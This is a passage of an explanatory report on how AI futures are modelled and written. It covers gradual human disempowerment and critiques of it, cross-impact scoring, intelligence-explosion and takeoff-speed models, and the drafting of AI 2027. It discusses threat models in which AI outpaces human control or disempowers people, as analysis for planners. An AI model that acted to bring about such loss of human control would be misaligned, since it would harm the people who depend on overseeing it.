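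Other researchers have turned the idea into explicit chains of causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, and people then lose their jobs and can't afford basic needs. The flowchart shows where a government might step in, since a welfare system could keep people who lose their jobs from also losing their incomes. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive. They delegate decisions to AI, people lose the skills to make those decisions, and eventually nobody is able to contest them. Sahoo describes the actors and the process but doesn't say how fast the change happens, and every step leads to the next.

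### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only positive feedback. In both, people lose their jobs, their privacy and their political influence, and hardly anyone organises to prevent it. He traces this to technological determinism, because they extend current trends and take present attitudes for granted. As a remedy, he describes five families of social mechanism that could redirect AI's development.

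The first family concerns interpretation. People act on their beliefs about a technology, true or not, and their actions can make those beliefs come true, as in the bank run described earlier. Jedlička points out that when a company cuts jobs, the real reason may matter less than what the public blames. A firm that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway could strengthen a movement against AI.

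Mobilisation and countermobilisation come next. English textile workers, the Luddites, fought the introduction of power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects AI to threaten many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines them facing a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose incomes depend on the technology and who would defend it.

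Path dependence and lock-in make early decisions hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its civil war, and the Union victory sped up the adoption of a common one. Jedlička expects some early decisions about AI to last in the same way, such as whether developers let anyone download their models or which political topics they train them to avoid.

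The fourth family is divergence between political systems. The European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese government can control both the use of AI and what people say about it in public. The United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would disempower people everywhere in the same way.

Attachment and reactance are psychological. Some people will grow attached to AI systems and defend them. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children bonded within days with robots that offered touch and warmth but could not speak. Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, could turn other people against systems that watch them or direct their behaviour.

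These families vary in how much they explain. Lock-in describes a clear process, but divergence mainly explains why other mechanisms would work differently from place to place. Attachment and reactance predict opposite responses to the same technology. Unless a planner can specify who will respond in which way, and under what conditions, the pair could explain any outcome after the event. Jedlička acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios, and suggests that future research specify the conditions under which each becomes decisive.

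He also offers his historical cases as analogies that may suggest what to look for, not as tests. A test would have to include technologies that spread without a revolt, and people fought over most of his examples. He says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Their history is good evidence that people will resist a technology that takes their work, but much weaker evidence that they will change its course.

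### Is the criticism fair?

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have replied to Jedlička, but their earlier work answers part of his criticism. Kasirzadeh includes resistance, although it makes matters worse. Citizens object to surveillance, governments respond with more surveillance, and riots deepen the final crisis. She also allows for temporary recoveries and describes a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. So she assumes that corrective forces exist, but says little about what they are or why they would eventually fail.

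Institutions that need people must take some account of what people want. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues depends on this corrective force and is about how it weakens. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, another critique, observes that their framework requires enough agreement between institutions and human interests to keep such corrections working. The claim that they include only positive feedback is therefore too strong. Jedlička has a stronger case when he complains that they give little attention to organised opposition and how it might succeed.

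Kulveit also rejects determinism. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a thread of brief online posts, he criticises an essay by the automation company Mechanize for treating the full automation of work as inevitable. He objects that this denies human agency, and describes a race between people who build technology for coordination and people who want to make human labour worthless.

In the same thread he quotes a 2023 comment in which Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of the Mechanize essay, describes a gradual loss of human power in six steps. Barnett's version of gradual disempowerment included negative feedback, because he thought people might use AI to predict this outcome and avoid it. He gave that as his main reason for putting its probability at no more than 50%.

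Resistance might also fail or never start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because people judge a culture by preferences they learned from it. If AI gradually changes those preferences, people may never feel that they have lost anything. This would undermine Jedlička's mobilisation in culture, but the argument is less convincing for employment, where a lost job is easy to notice. The paper accepts that people can, in principle, recognise economic and political losses.

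Force could also defeat a movement that does start. One participant in the discussion of Kulveit's posts argues that modern armies could already suppress far larger unrest than they do, and that economic power and culture help restrain them. If AI weakened both restraints, a revolt that might succeed in 2028 could fail in 2035. The outcome would then depend more on people resisting early enough than on their resisting at all, and neither Jedlička nor the scenarios he criticises offer a way to estimate whether they would act in time.

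A scenario that spelled out its mechanisms would at least show where such disagreements lie. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* is an online post about how people avoid the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. In the discussion of the post, one reader describes specialists who each assume that some other part of society will solve the problem. An economist might rely on the state, for example, and a political scientist on the market. Another reader asks for complete example histories, so that anyone who expects the state to handle the problem has to describe what the state will look like in five years. A third proposes a diagram of causes, so that critics can point to missing arrows.

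### The case for leaving causes open

The Government Office for Science focuses on outcomes in 2030 rather than individual models' progress, because AI improves so quickly that an account of that progress could soon be out of date. These outcomes include how far people will still have an advantage over AI in different cognitive tasks and what that will mean in practice.

This is a good reason to leave out technical details, but it applies less well to social causes. "Managers stop replacing clerks when AI costs less than a recruit" will remain plausible whichever company has the best model. Precise outcomes can also date quickly. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, which gave an exact time horizon for 2030, was out of date as soon as it appeared.

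A stronger argument for leaving out the cause is that one outcome can have many causes. Suppose planners think there is a 15% chance that unreliable systems will be the main reason for low adoption in 2030, and a 10% chance that organised resistance will be. Together they give low adoption a 25% chance. A scenario that includes only unreliable systems covers 60% of those cases, and any further detail would narrow it again. A ministry that only has to estimate its tax revenue may not need to know the cause if the economic effects are the same.

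Experts who disagree about causes can also work from the same set of outcomes. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI. A workshop that required them to agree on causes might never finish. The study compares AI planning with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is.

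But they also explain why decision-makers make little use of forecasts. A minister who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening does not learn whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely. A scenario that describes only an outcome has the same weakness. It can help a ministry cope with low adoption, but it gives little guidance on how to raise it.

The British scenarios are also limited by their assumption that the UK government takes no new action, because organised resistance works partly by persuading governments to legislate. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, but the scenario does not show this leading to legislation. The Government Office for Science concedes that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it leads to significant government intervention.

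Planners can also agree on an outcome and write two or three alternative mechanisms for it, as in the table above. The experts then need to agree only that the outcome is worth preparing for, and the ministry can see which of its policies depend on a particular cause. The Centre for Future Generations did the reverse, writing one history for each scenario and giving it two endings. The drawback of writing several mechanisms is length, since five outcomes with three mechanisms each would need fifteen explanations.

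### Rival theories of change

The mechanisms that planners think of depend on their theory of change, even if they have never stated one. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about how technology changes history, and less about AI itself. They divide the participants in this debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it for various reasons.

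Transformationalists have often started from trends. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress, extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. A trend like this describes how fast change happens and what results, but not who causes it, so it gives no reason why the growth should continue.

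Later writers gave reasons for the change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that each technology eventually levels off but its successor improves faster, so overall progress keeps accelerating. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge added competition as a cause, arguing that people would do whatever it took to be the first to build superintelligent machines. Because competition depends on people's choices, a planner can ask what would make the competitors stop, such as a treaty that each side could verify.

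People can also read the same figures differently. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes a debate between the views in *AI 2027* and those in *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to have substantial consequences, as earlier general technologies did, but think it is very unlikely to transform the human condition.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their work, objects to their comparison of AI's spread with that of the personal computer. It instead compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which became widespread in years rather than decades. It also criticizes their survey of adults for omitting business use. The choice of comparison matters because it implies a view of what slows a technology's spread. Households had to buy a computer, but most can use AI on devices they already own.

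Suppose AI agents can settle nine out of ten insurance claims, the law makes dismissals expensive, and clerks are worried. Three planners could accept all these facts and still write different scenarios:

- A technological determinist expects the cheaper method to win everywhere. The law delays the change by a few years, and claims departments are nearly empty by the early 2030s.
- An institutional theorist expects rules and habits to have lasting effects. Insurers in countries with strong labour law turn their clerks into checkers, while insurers elsewhere close whole departments, and the difference persists.
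- A conflict theorist looks at who gains and loses power. The result depends on whether clerks organise while insurers still need them, because a strike achieves little once the employer can manage without the strikers.

Each of these theories has some use. Jedlička criticises determinism but credits it with identifying hard limits, such as the supply of energy, that rule some futures out. He also repeats a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Determinism can help planners work out which options technology might open up, while the other two theories are more useful for working out what people will do next.

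Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society around it, then placing each AI scenario in several societies. This is meant to keep planners from relying on technology alone. Their main example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped the first bombs at the end of a world war. If several countries had built the bomb in the early 1930s, they would have had it during the Depression and the rise of Hitler.

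Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not claim to know what would have followed. The bombs might have deterred a war or made one far worse. Using their method, the labour ministry would be reminded that AI could arrive during a recession as easily as during a boom, but it would still need a mechanism to work out what difference the timing makes.

### When a scenario changes the future it describes

A theory of change can alter events if enough people believe it. Jedlička gives the example of Karl Marx, who predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists. Political movements adopted his theory and tried to make its predictions come true, while their opponents organised against them.

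Beliefs about AI may have similar effects. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe transformative AI is inevitable feel pressure to build it before anyone else does, which speeds up its development. The same belief can also lead to attempts at control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and many leading researchers signed it. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General cited the alarm among AI developers and proposed steps towards global governance of AI. That is good evidence that a warning can prompt a proposal, but it doesn't show that the proposal changed how anyone developed AI.

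Jedlička calls the large-scale version a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive and transforms society. A social singularity is an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting the technological one, and it could come first. It might prevent the technological singularity if frightened people persuaded their governments to stop AI development.

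The labour ministry could face a small version of this problem. If it published the rapid office scenario, in which claims departments close, school leavers might avoid office training. Insurers that could no longer find recruits would then buy AI systems sooner, and the scenario would help bring about the closures it described. Alternatively, unions might read it, demand limits on automation and save the jobs. The outcome depends partly on who reads the scenario first and what they can do about it.

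Self-defeating scenarios are hard to judge fairly. If the departments stay open, the ministry can claim that its warning worked, even if the scenario was simply wrong. Stating a mechanism helps to tell these two cases apart. If the ministry had written beforehand that closures would follow unless unions won limits on automation, anyone could later check whether the unions had won them.

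## Putting influences into numbers

Planners often have to weigh several mechanisms at once. Rapid AI progress might leave computer systems easier to attack, while an agreement between governments might make them safer. A planner who expects both has to decide which effect is stronger. It is easy to leave that decision unstated in a story, but putting numbers on the influences makes it visible. Cross-impact balance does this for combinations of outcomes at a single date, and researchers use equations to follow change through time.

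### Scoring each influence

Ted Gordon and a colleague introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. Critics objected that it built complex calculations on experts' guesses. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a simpler method, which dates from 2001 and needs nothing harder than addition:

1. List the factors and the states each one could take.
2. Score how strongly each state favours or hinders every state of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3.
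3. Take one combination of states. For each factor, add up the scores that the rest of the combination gives to every possible state.
4. Keep the combination only if each chosen state has the highest total for its factor or ties for it.

The scores usually come from experts. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* also allows analysts to draw them from published research or their own experience.

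Suppose the labour ministry considers three factors. AI capability grows fast or slowly, computer security is weak or strong, and cooperation between governments is low or high. Each illustrative score below gives the effect on fast capability growth, weak security or low cooperation. The effect on the opposite state has the same score with the sign reversed.

| Influence of | on fast capability | on weak security | on low cooperation |
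|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow capability | | −1 | 0 |
| Weak security | 0 | | 0 |
| Strong security | 0 | | −1 |
| Low cooperation | +1 | +1 | |
| High cooperation | −1 | −2 | |

Three factors with two states each give eight combinations. In the next table, a positive total supports the fast, weak or low state. A negative total supports the slow, strong or high state, and zero allows either.

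| Combination | Capability total | Security total | Cooperation total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, weak, low | +1 | +3 | +1 | Survives |
| Fast, weak, high | −1 | 0 | +1 | Fails on capability and cooperation |
| Fast, strong, low | +1 | +3 | 0 | Fails on security |
| Fast, strong, high | −1 | 0 | 0 | Fails on capability |
| Slow, weak, low | +1 | 0 | 0 | Fails on capability |
| Slow, weak, high | −1 | −3 | 0 | Fails on security |
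| Slow, strong, low | +1 | 0 | −1 | Fails on capability and cooperation |
| Slow, strong, high | −1 | −3 | −1 | Survives |

Only two combinations remain. In one, AI advances fast, security is weak and governments are rivals. In the other, AI advances slowly, security is strong and governments cooperate.

The combination of fast progress, strong security and high cooperation fails only on capability, because the planners judged that rivalry speeds AI up and cooperation slows it down. If they decide instead that cooperation has no effect on the pace of AI, and set those scores to 0, this combination survives. So does the combination of slow progress, weak security and low cooperation, which brings the total to four scenarios. That one judgement therefore decides whether the ministry considers a future with fast AI, secure systems and cooperating governments, which it might well want to aim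 for.

That future is still fragile. Fast progress pushes security towards weak by 2 and high cooperation pushes it towards strong by 2, so the effects cancel. If the planners raised the score for fast progress to 3, it would fail again. Weimer-Jehle calls a surviving combination marginal if another state ties with one of its chosen states. With cooperation's effect on capability set to 0, all four surviving combinations are marginal, because nothing in the table influences capability any more.

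Cross-impact balance needs twice as many judgements as morphological analysis because experts score each pair of factors in both directions. But the table then shows which factor affects which, and the totals can reveal connections that nobody entered directly. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree, disagree or stay indifferent on a public question. Two of the 243 combinations are consistent with the scored influences, and in both of them Tom and Ray hold the same opinion. Neither directly influences the other, but Tom follows Helen, and Helen and Ray influence each other.

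A score gives the direction and strength of an influence but not the process behind it. Fast progress might weaken security because developers skip tests, or because attackers master new tools before defenders do, and the score would be +2 in both cases. The method also assumes that influences add up. If fast progress weakened security only while governments were rivals, a single score from capability to security could not express that. Weimer-Jehle proves that cross-impact balance can in principle carry out any computation, so planners could represent this condition by adding factors, but they would have to think of it first.

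One way to search for survivors produces a series of steps that looks like a history. The analyst starts from any combination and repeatedly switches each losing state to the one with the highest total. With the original scores, (fast, strong, high) becomes (slow, strong, high) in one step. Weimer-Jehle gives four rules for choosing which states to switch and how far. All four find the same survivors, but different rules can lead from the same starting point to different survivors, so the steps are poor evidence about the order of events. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) adds separate time periods to the method. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) covers 2025 to 2050 and changes the scores when a shock occurs. The scores in both papers still don't measure how fast change happens.

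### A feedback loop in one equation

Speed matters most in scenarios where AI improves AI research. Better systems help researchers build still better ones in a positive feedback loop, but ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A writer can make either effect sound decisive, so researchers have tried to work out which is larger.

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Let L be the amount of research effort. A grows at this rate, as a proportion of its current level:

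growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps, and is usually at most 1 because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces this form to Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

If a fixed number of humans do the research, only the second effect changes over time. With β = 0.5, doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last.

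Now suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, doubling software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 because more research gets done and divides it by 1.41 because new ideas are harder to find, so growth speeds up slightly. With λ = 0.4, the extra research multiplies the growth rate by only 1.32, so growth slows.

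| λ (with β = 0.5) | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling, if the first takes a year | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.93 times as long | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | Equally long | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 1.07 times as long | 2 years | 13.9 years |

A small difference in one exponent determines whether improvement speeds up or slows down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this balance with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. It argues that improvement starts to amplify itself when this number crosses a threshold, however intelligent the AI is.

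Researchers often summarise the balance as a ratio, r = λ/β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the table, r is 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. This is a much faster acceleration than in the first row of the table because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the rate of acceleration also depends on the gap between λ and β and on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues also warn that their estimates rely on limited data and a simplified model.

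AI does not yet do all the research, so a different threshold applies today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. In their model, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made researchers more than 15% more productive. They assumed that AI had made research four times as productive over the previous two years, which they considered very likely too high. Even that assumption implied a productivity gain of only 9% per point. This result is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes research after AI has taken it over.

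### What the loop may run into

The simple equation has no term for experiments. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a million AI researchers with no spare chips might achieve little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to see whether research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so more AI labour could keep progress accelerating. In their alternative model, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labour could hardly replace computing power. The two models produced opposite results from the same data because they rest on different judgements about how AI research works.

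Chan and colleagues say it is unclear which is right. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest systems, but they already use them to predict some results and could get better at it. Training data could also run short, though AI research is better suited to automation than biology is, because agents can quickly test whether a change to a program worked.

Ord has a different objection, which is that the equation can make A infinite in a finite time. With λ = 0.6, each doubling is shorter than the last, and all of them together take no more than 15 years. He doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since some limit would intervene. He points out that the equation lets better software improve research at once, whereas developers have to train a new system before they can use it. He calls the time needed to go round the loop the *generation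 time*. If it has a fixed minimum, growth may be extremely fast but can't become infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how far this would slow the loop. Developers can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one.

Ord also notes that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour but no gain in its intelligence. He regards that as a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence too. He shows that other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The choice of equation can therefore matter as much as the values of λ and β.

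### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put the loop into a larger model. He asked how long *takeoff* would last, meaning the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

The model relies on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result doubles effective compute. Davidson estimated how much effective compute AI would need to perform all cognitive tasks, and how much less it would need to perform 20% of them. The length of takeoff is the time effective compute takes to grow from the smaller amount to the larger. If the larger amount were 10,000 times the smaller and effective compute grew tenfold each year, takeoff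 would last four years.

Feedback shortens this period. Davidson divided research on AI software and on chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Developers also spend more money on chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model's estimate was about three years from 20% to 100%, and less than a year more for AI to become significantly superhuman.

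An earlier model had no term for AI improving itself. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding one in Davidson's model brought the median date for human-level AI ten years closer. His model also includes partial automation and chip research. A later model, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, leaves these out to examine software progress after full automation more closely.

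Analysts can measure how much computing power developers use and, less exactly, how quickly algorithms improve. Nobody can yet measure how much effective compute would automate every cognitive task. Davidson's estimate of that amount starts from comparisons with the human brain, and the size of the gap below that estimate is also a judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, coded the model and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, offers a website where readers can enter their own values.

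Trent Kannegieter gave Davidson five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them. Computing power and algorithms, which can be measured, have both since improved faster than Davidson assumed. This suggests earlier dates, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about the inputs nobody could measure.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a more detailed model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the comparison with the brain by a trend in AI performance, and follows AI research through three stages:

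- **Automating coding.** The model extends the trend in time horizons until AI can replace all of a leading developer's programmers. It adjusts the trend for changes in computing power and staff, and for help from AI itself.
- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI can match the best human researcher and make all the others unnecessary.
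- **Improvement without humans.** AI systems now do all the research. Depending on the inputs, they reach superintelligence within months, or progress fades until developers add more computing power.

The last stage, like the simple equation, balances two effects. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, while new ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. In the project's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median values, each takes 1.2 times as long if only taste improves. The model still allows for an intelligence explosion, because the project runs it many times with different values, and the doublings get shorter in 38% of the runs. Even when they don't get shorter, growing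 supplies of computing power can produce a fast takeoff.

The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The time horizons come from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The project infers how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The hardest input to estimate is the time horizon that AI would need to replace every programmer, because nobody has seen such a system. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised how quickly time horizons double because of new measurements, but it cut the required horizon from three years to one because a single new model had impressed the forecasters.

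The authors also adjust the results by judgement. In December 2025 Eli Lifland made the model's median date for full coding automation more than a year later, to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which the model did not include.

### Criticisms and revisions

The earlier modelling accompanied *AI 2027*, along with five research supplements and computer code. The blogger titotal attacked it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the AI Futures Project later found serious faults in it. The model did not make software gains harder to achieve as they accumulated, so if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely. It also exaggerated how much AI would help before AI could do all the coding, partly because of a programming error. Correcting these faults moved the median date by about two years, more than new evidence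 did.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new model for depending too heavily on one guess. One of the new model's 33 parameters determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it alone can move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

METR's model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that some tasks always remain for humans, which limits the pace of research. If AI instantly does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and research goes twice as fast. At 99%, research is up to 100 times as fast, before allowing for diminishing returns. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. The model's author spent about 15 hours on it and calls its inputs educated guesses. Varying them showed that the results depend most on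 β and on how much better AI must get to take over more tasks. Even setting β to 0.9 delayed the median only to 2034.

METR concluded that simplifying the larger model changes its results fairly little. This is evidence that the details METR removed have little effect on the results. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is right, because METR based its simpler model on the larger one and kept the same general account of how better software leads to more automation.

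The AI Futures Project agreed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. It added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The uplift method can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take 44 months if present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, and 13 months if it were 4, the average from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The range from 13 to 44 months is much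 narrower than 2028 to 2049, though the other two inputs are uncertain too.

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave almost the same date. However, he chose the inputs for all of them, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its authors may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR report on Anthropic to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They also inferred that each point on the capabilities index had recently raised research speed by more than before, so the two-year average of 9% may understate how close AI now is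 to the threshold.

They responded partly by keeping only the runs that matched the new estimate, which brought their forecasts forward sharply. This correction is sensible if only the inputs were wrong. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt its equations, and selecting runs cannot fix those. The team looked for errors in both the inputs and the equations and reached no firm conclusion. When it also required runs to match an estimate for May, the forecasts became slower again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned that past observations are noisy and that small changes in acceleration can greatly alter the dates. He agreed with the direction of the team's change but thought it went somewhat too far.

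Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test such models as thoroughly as they test climate and economic models, and compare their predictions with events. AI automated little of its own research before 2025, so there is little earlier data to test against, and METR doubts that anyone can usefully test its model on data from that period. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can't estimate r properly without knowing how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Outsiders lack these figures, and Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider making companies report them.

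### Changing the numbers

Even with rough inputs, a table of scores or a simulation lets a reader change one judgement and see what follows. The ministry's planners can discover that their view of cooperation has ruled out an attractive future. METR's test suggests that better evidence on β would improve forecasts more than a better estimate of the relative importance of labour and computing power in research. These comparisons are often more trustworthy than the forecast dates. Epoch AI likewise recommends GATE, its model of AI and the economy, for studying general patterns and considers it much less reliable for exact figures.

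However, readers can only vary the factors that a model includes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model had no delay for retraining systems with new algorithms, so changing its parameters could not show what such a delay would do. When the team added one, takeoff became somewhat slower, and the team suspects it has missed other similar delays. It also leaves out some causes deliberately. Its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A labour ministry running the model would therefore never see a future in which striking clerks persuade parliament to limit automation.

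## Writing a scenario forward, step by step

A written story can include the clerks on strike that the AI Futures Model leaves out, because the author needs only a reasonable idea of what they would do next, not an equation. But the author can also add events that have very little support, and readers may not notice which ones those are.

### One year at a time

The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he wrote for a workshop while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He wrote a history of 2022, treated it as if it had happened, and asked what would follow in 2023. He repeated this for each year up to 2026. He objected that most authors start with an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't heading for an ending chosen in advance.

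Suppose the labour ministry decides at the outset that half of an insurer's 1,000 claims clerks will have gone by 2030. Its writer must then explain the loss of 500 clerks, and will probably choose mass dismissals. A writer who works forward starts with managers who stop replacing leavers in 2027. A tenth of the clerks leave that year, so 900 remain. In 2028 other insurers have stopped hiring too, so only one clerk in twenty leaves, and 855 remain. By 2029 the AI agents are much better but the department is hardly smaller, so managers must either pay clerks who have little to do or dismiss them. A writer who started from the target would have missed this decision and its rough date.

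In Kokotajlo's story, companies turn text-predicting models into chatbots in 2022. Developers combine models into what he called bureaucracies, which split a large task into many smaller calls to a model. By 2025 they care more about letting models run longer before answering than about making them bigger, and useful assistants arrive in 2026. In a second chain of events, about propaganda, campaigners and companies use AI to test which messages change people's minds. Regulation is patchy, and by 2026 the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship.

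In an interview for Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo later said he worked out the technical steps by taking an existing technology and asking what people would obviously do with it next. For example, developers can train a model that predicts text to hold a conversation. That model can then write notes to itself while it works, and several such models can check one another. The propaganda chain had a weaker basis because it depended on what companies and politicians would want to do.

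He admitted in 2021 that he had made many things up. At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. Still, writing the scenario led him to questions he would otherwise have missed. He told Collier that he only thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings and desires once the story had reached that point. He also regretted skipping some arithmetic. In his scenario, AI assistants in 2026 play video games with their users. If he had roughly compared the cost of processing game video with the small extra revenue, he would have seen that companies had little reason to offer this.

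### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and three other researchers used the same method for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the whole draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

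The team attached numbers to almost everything, including computing power, revenue and the speed of research. It expressed research speed as a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

Numbers like these make contradictions easier to find. In June 2027 the leading company's multiplier reaches 10. But algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from extra computing power, which still grows at its normal rate. The overall pace is therefore the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5 times normal. An author who had written only that AI "transformed research" could easily have overlooked the slower growth in computing power.

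The AI Futures Project says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. Its first attempt ended in disaster, so it went back to a decision in October 2027 and wrote a more hopeful branch from there. The team found this second ending harder to write because it was trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. This meant the team worked partly backwards from the outcome, an approach Kokotajlo had criticised in 2021. The second ending is useful as an account of what a good outcome might require, but that the team could write it is poor evidence that such an outcome is likely.

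The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario appeared, but their median dates were later. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the event comes later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about an 80% chance of events moving more slowly.

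### From better agents to a committee vote

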